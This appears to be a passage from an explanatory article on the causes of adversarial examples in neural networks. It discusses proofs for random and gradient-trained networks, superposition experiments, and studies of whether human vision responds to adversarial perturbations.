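Networks with random weights, which have learned nothing from data, have adversarial examples of a kind. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) extends earlier proofs of this from fully connected networks, in which every unit receives the whole input, to convolutional ones. Some of the earlier proofs also show that a single gradient step produces an adversarial perturbation.

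Daniely's proof uses the fact that the usual random starting weights have no preferred direction. For a fully connected network, drawing new weights for the first layer has the same effect as keeping the weights and rotating the input at random. Suppose also that reversing the sign of the input reverses the sign of the score. Then half of the rotated inputs have a positive score and half a negative one. An isoperimetric inequality for rotations, similar to the one for the sphere, implies that nearly every rotated input is close to one with the opposite sign. With a probability of at least 1 − 2·exp(−τ²/32), a perturbation no longer than

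τ‖x‖/√(d − 2)

is enough to change the sign of the score, where d is the input dimension and τ can be any positive number. A separate theorem covers ReLU networks of fixed depth.

For a probability of 95%, τ must be about 10.9. The guaranteed perturbation is then at most 20% of the input's length for 3,072 dimensions and 2.8% for 150,528. In the convolutional version, d is the number of values at each position. This is three for a colour photograph, so the bound is not useful for a first layer that reads ordinary pixels.

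These theorems show that sensitivity can arise without any influence from data. But an untrained network has no accuracy to lose, and a change in the sign of its score is not an error. Training also changes the weights, so the proofs do not explain why the trained network is fragile.

### When training picks the fragile network

*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) proves that gradient training can produce a fragile network even when a robust one fits the same data. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extends the result from the training points to new inputs, and also covers training sets much larger than the input dimension.

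In Frei and colleagues' setting, the data form k clusters in d dimensions, and each cluster belongs to one of two classes. The cluster centres have length √d and are nearly perpendicular to one another. For example, with 100 very tight clusters in 10,000 dimensions, 50 in each class, each centre has length 100 and any two centres are about 141 apart.

A robust two-layer ReLU network for these data has one unit per cluster. Each unit has a negative bias large enough to keep its output at zero unless the input lies mostly in the direction of that cluster's centre. In the example, a typical input must move a distance of about 50 before its own unit switches off or another switches on.

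A network with only two units can be just as accurate. One unit sums the evidence for all 50 clusters of the first class, and the other does the same for the second class. But an attacker can now change the evidence for all 100 clusters slightly at once. These changes add up, and a perturbation of length 10, or √(d/k), reverses the label.

Gradient training favours the second kind of solution because of the size of the weights. When gradient descent takes very small steps and the training loss becomes small enough, the weights θ approach, in direction, a solution of the first-order conditions for the problem

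minimise ½‖θ‖², subject to yᵢN(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example

where N is the network's score. Training therefore tends towards small weights that still give every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. For a linear classifier, smaller weights put the boundary farther from the data. For a ReLU network, they need not. In the example, ½‖θ‖² is about 100 for the robust network, mainly because of its biases, and about 0.14 for the one with two units.

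Frei and colleagues proved that every network satisfying these conditions classifies nearly all new inputs correctly. They also proved that a single perturbation, added to inputs of one class and subtracted from inputs of the other, changes the network's predictions for nearly all of them. The perturbation's length is at most proportional to √(d/k) when both classes have a fixed share of the clusters. Using a wider network or a different random initialization does not prevent this. The perturbation depends only on the data distribution, so the same perturbation works on different trained networks.

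Frei and colleagues describe the network that training approaches in the limit, so this fragility does not fade with longer training, unlike the sensitivity that leftover random weights can cause off the data manifold. *Feature Averaging*, a 2024 follow-up, studies a similar set of clusters and attributes the fragility to gradient descent's tendency to average the features of many clusters.

The proofs cover two-layer networks and data in nearly perpendicular clusters, which photographs do not form. The proofs show that training can cause fragility, but they do not measure how much of the fragility in image classifiers comes from training.

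### More features than dimensions

A network may also be fragile because of how it stores what it has learned. Researchers often describe a feature inside a network as a direction in the space of a layer's outputs. A layer with 20 units has room for only 20 perpendicular directions, but it can represent more than 20 features if their directions are not all perpendicular, which is called superposition. Superposition works on ordinary inputs because most features are absent at any one time, so few of them interfere.

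Suppose that 100 features share 20 dimensions evenly. The overlap between two feature directions is then typically about 0.2. If one other feature is fully present, with a value of 1, it can raise the network's reading of a given feature by about 0.2, which a negative bias can cancel. But if an attacker changes all 99 other features by only 0.1 each, up or down according to the sign of the overlap, the false reading is 99 × 0.1 × 0.2, or about 2, twice what the real feature would produce.

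Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this mechanism in small networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. They trained 30 networks on data that ranged from having all features present to having only a tenth present at a time. When features were rarer, the networks packed more of them into each dimension, and attacks could cause larger reconstruction errors. The one exception was a dip in vulnerability when the networks arranged features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension.

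Gorton and Lewis could not control superposition in a real image network, so they compared ImageNet networks that other researchers had trained against L2 perturbations of different sizes. For each network, they trained sparse autoencoders, which try to reconstruct a layer's outputs from a few active features at a time. The autoencoders reconstructed the layer outputs of more robust networks better, which they interpret as a sign of less superposition. PGD attacks also raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351.

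This evidence is indirect, because a layer whose outputs vary in fewer directions would also be easier to reconstruct, even if its features overlapped just as much. Gorton and Lewis call the network a ResNet-18, but the layer widths they list, from 256 to 2,048, are those of a ResNet-50.

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) is a later version of the vision-transformer study described earlier. It also includes a task for which the best perturbation can be calculated. Each input contains evidence for several classes, and the correct label is the class with the most evidence in total. The network has to pass this information through fewer numbers than there are classes, so the class directions must overlap. Stevinson and colleagues calculated the best perturbation from these overlaps and compared it with the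 one PGD found. The cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 for identical directions, was between 0.92 and 0.97.

When the network had one dimension for each class, none of 1,000 attacks changed its answer while leaving the correct answer the same. But a network that solves this task perfectly has no errors for an attacker to find. The narrower networks were over 95% accurate, and some may have made mistakes on ordinary inputs too. The experiment therefore does not fully separate the effect of overlapping features from the effect of a higher error rate.

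The data determined how well attacks transferred. When the inputs were independent of each other, networks trained from different random starts arranged their class directions differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When certain classes tended to appear together in a fixed cyclic pattern, the networks arranged their class directions in nearly the same way, and 98% transferred.

Stevinson and colleagues call superposition sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability. It was enough to produce adversarial examples in their artificial task, but other weaknesses can produce them too, and an attack exploits whichever needs the smallest perturbation. For example, attacks on their image classifiers still succeeded when the last layer had a dimension for every class and the overlaps were much smaller. A wide layer can also behave like a narrow one. With a stronger penalty on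 large weights, a CIFAR-10 network effectively used 6 dimensions instead of 29, and the correlation between an attack's actual effects on the other classes and those predicted from the overlaps rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

### Do people respond to the same patterns?

If non-robust features belong to the images, human vision might also respond to them slightly. In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues made perturbations that fooled several networks and showed the perturbed pictures to people for less than a tenth of a second. The perturbations influenced which of two classes people chose. In 2023, Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit and asked people which of two perturbed pictures looked more like a cat, for example. People chose the one perturbed towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no colour value had changed by more than 2 steps out of 255.

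The effect on people is far weaker than the effect on networks, which such perturbations can fool almost every time. Still, the fact that people are affected at all makes it less likely that the perturbations are meaningless outside the networks they were made for. But it does not show that people use non-robust features to recognise objects, since a perturbation may also contain faint traces of robust features, such as edges or textures.

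### Telling the causes apart

The fixed-rule relabelling experiment is the best evidence that the data contribute, because the new network must have learned patterns that predict the labels of ordinary photographs to classify them accurately. The black and white squares isolate the model's contribution, since a robust classifier is easy to find and the same network was robust earlier in training. Frei and colleagues' theorem isolates the training method's contribution by comparing two accurate networks on the same data.

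Transfer and universal perturbations fit both explanations. Networks could share a weakness because they learn the same predictive pattern from the data, or because the same training method leads them to the same fragile solution. Superposition also involves both causes: the width of a layer limits how many features can have separate directions, and the data affect which features overlap.

In Frei and colleagues' setting, adversarial examples come from both the data and the model, because the data make a fragile solution possible and gradient training produces it. The perturbation points along a sum of all the cluster centres in which those of one class are added and those of the other are subtracted. An input's position along this direction predicts its class almost perfectly, but a small perturbation can reverse it, so it is a non-robust feature of the data. The robust network is accurate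 without being sensitive to this feature. For photographs, nobody has yet trained a robust network that matches the accuracy of the best ordinary ones, so it is unclear how much of the ordinary networks' fragility different training could avoid.
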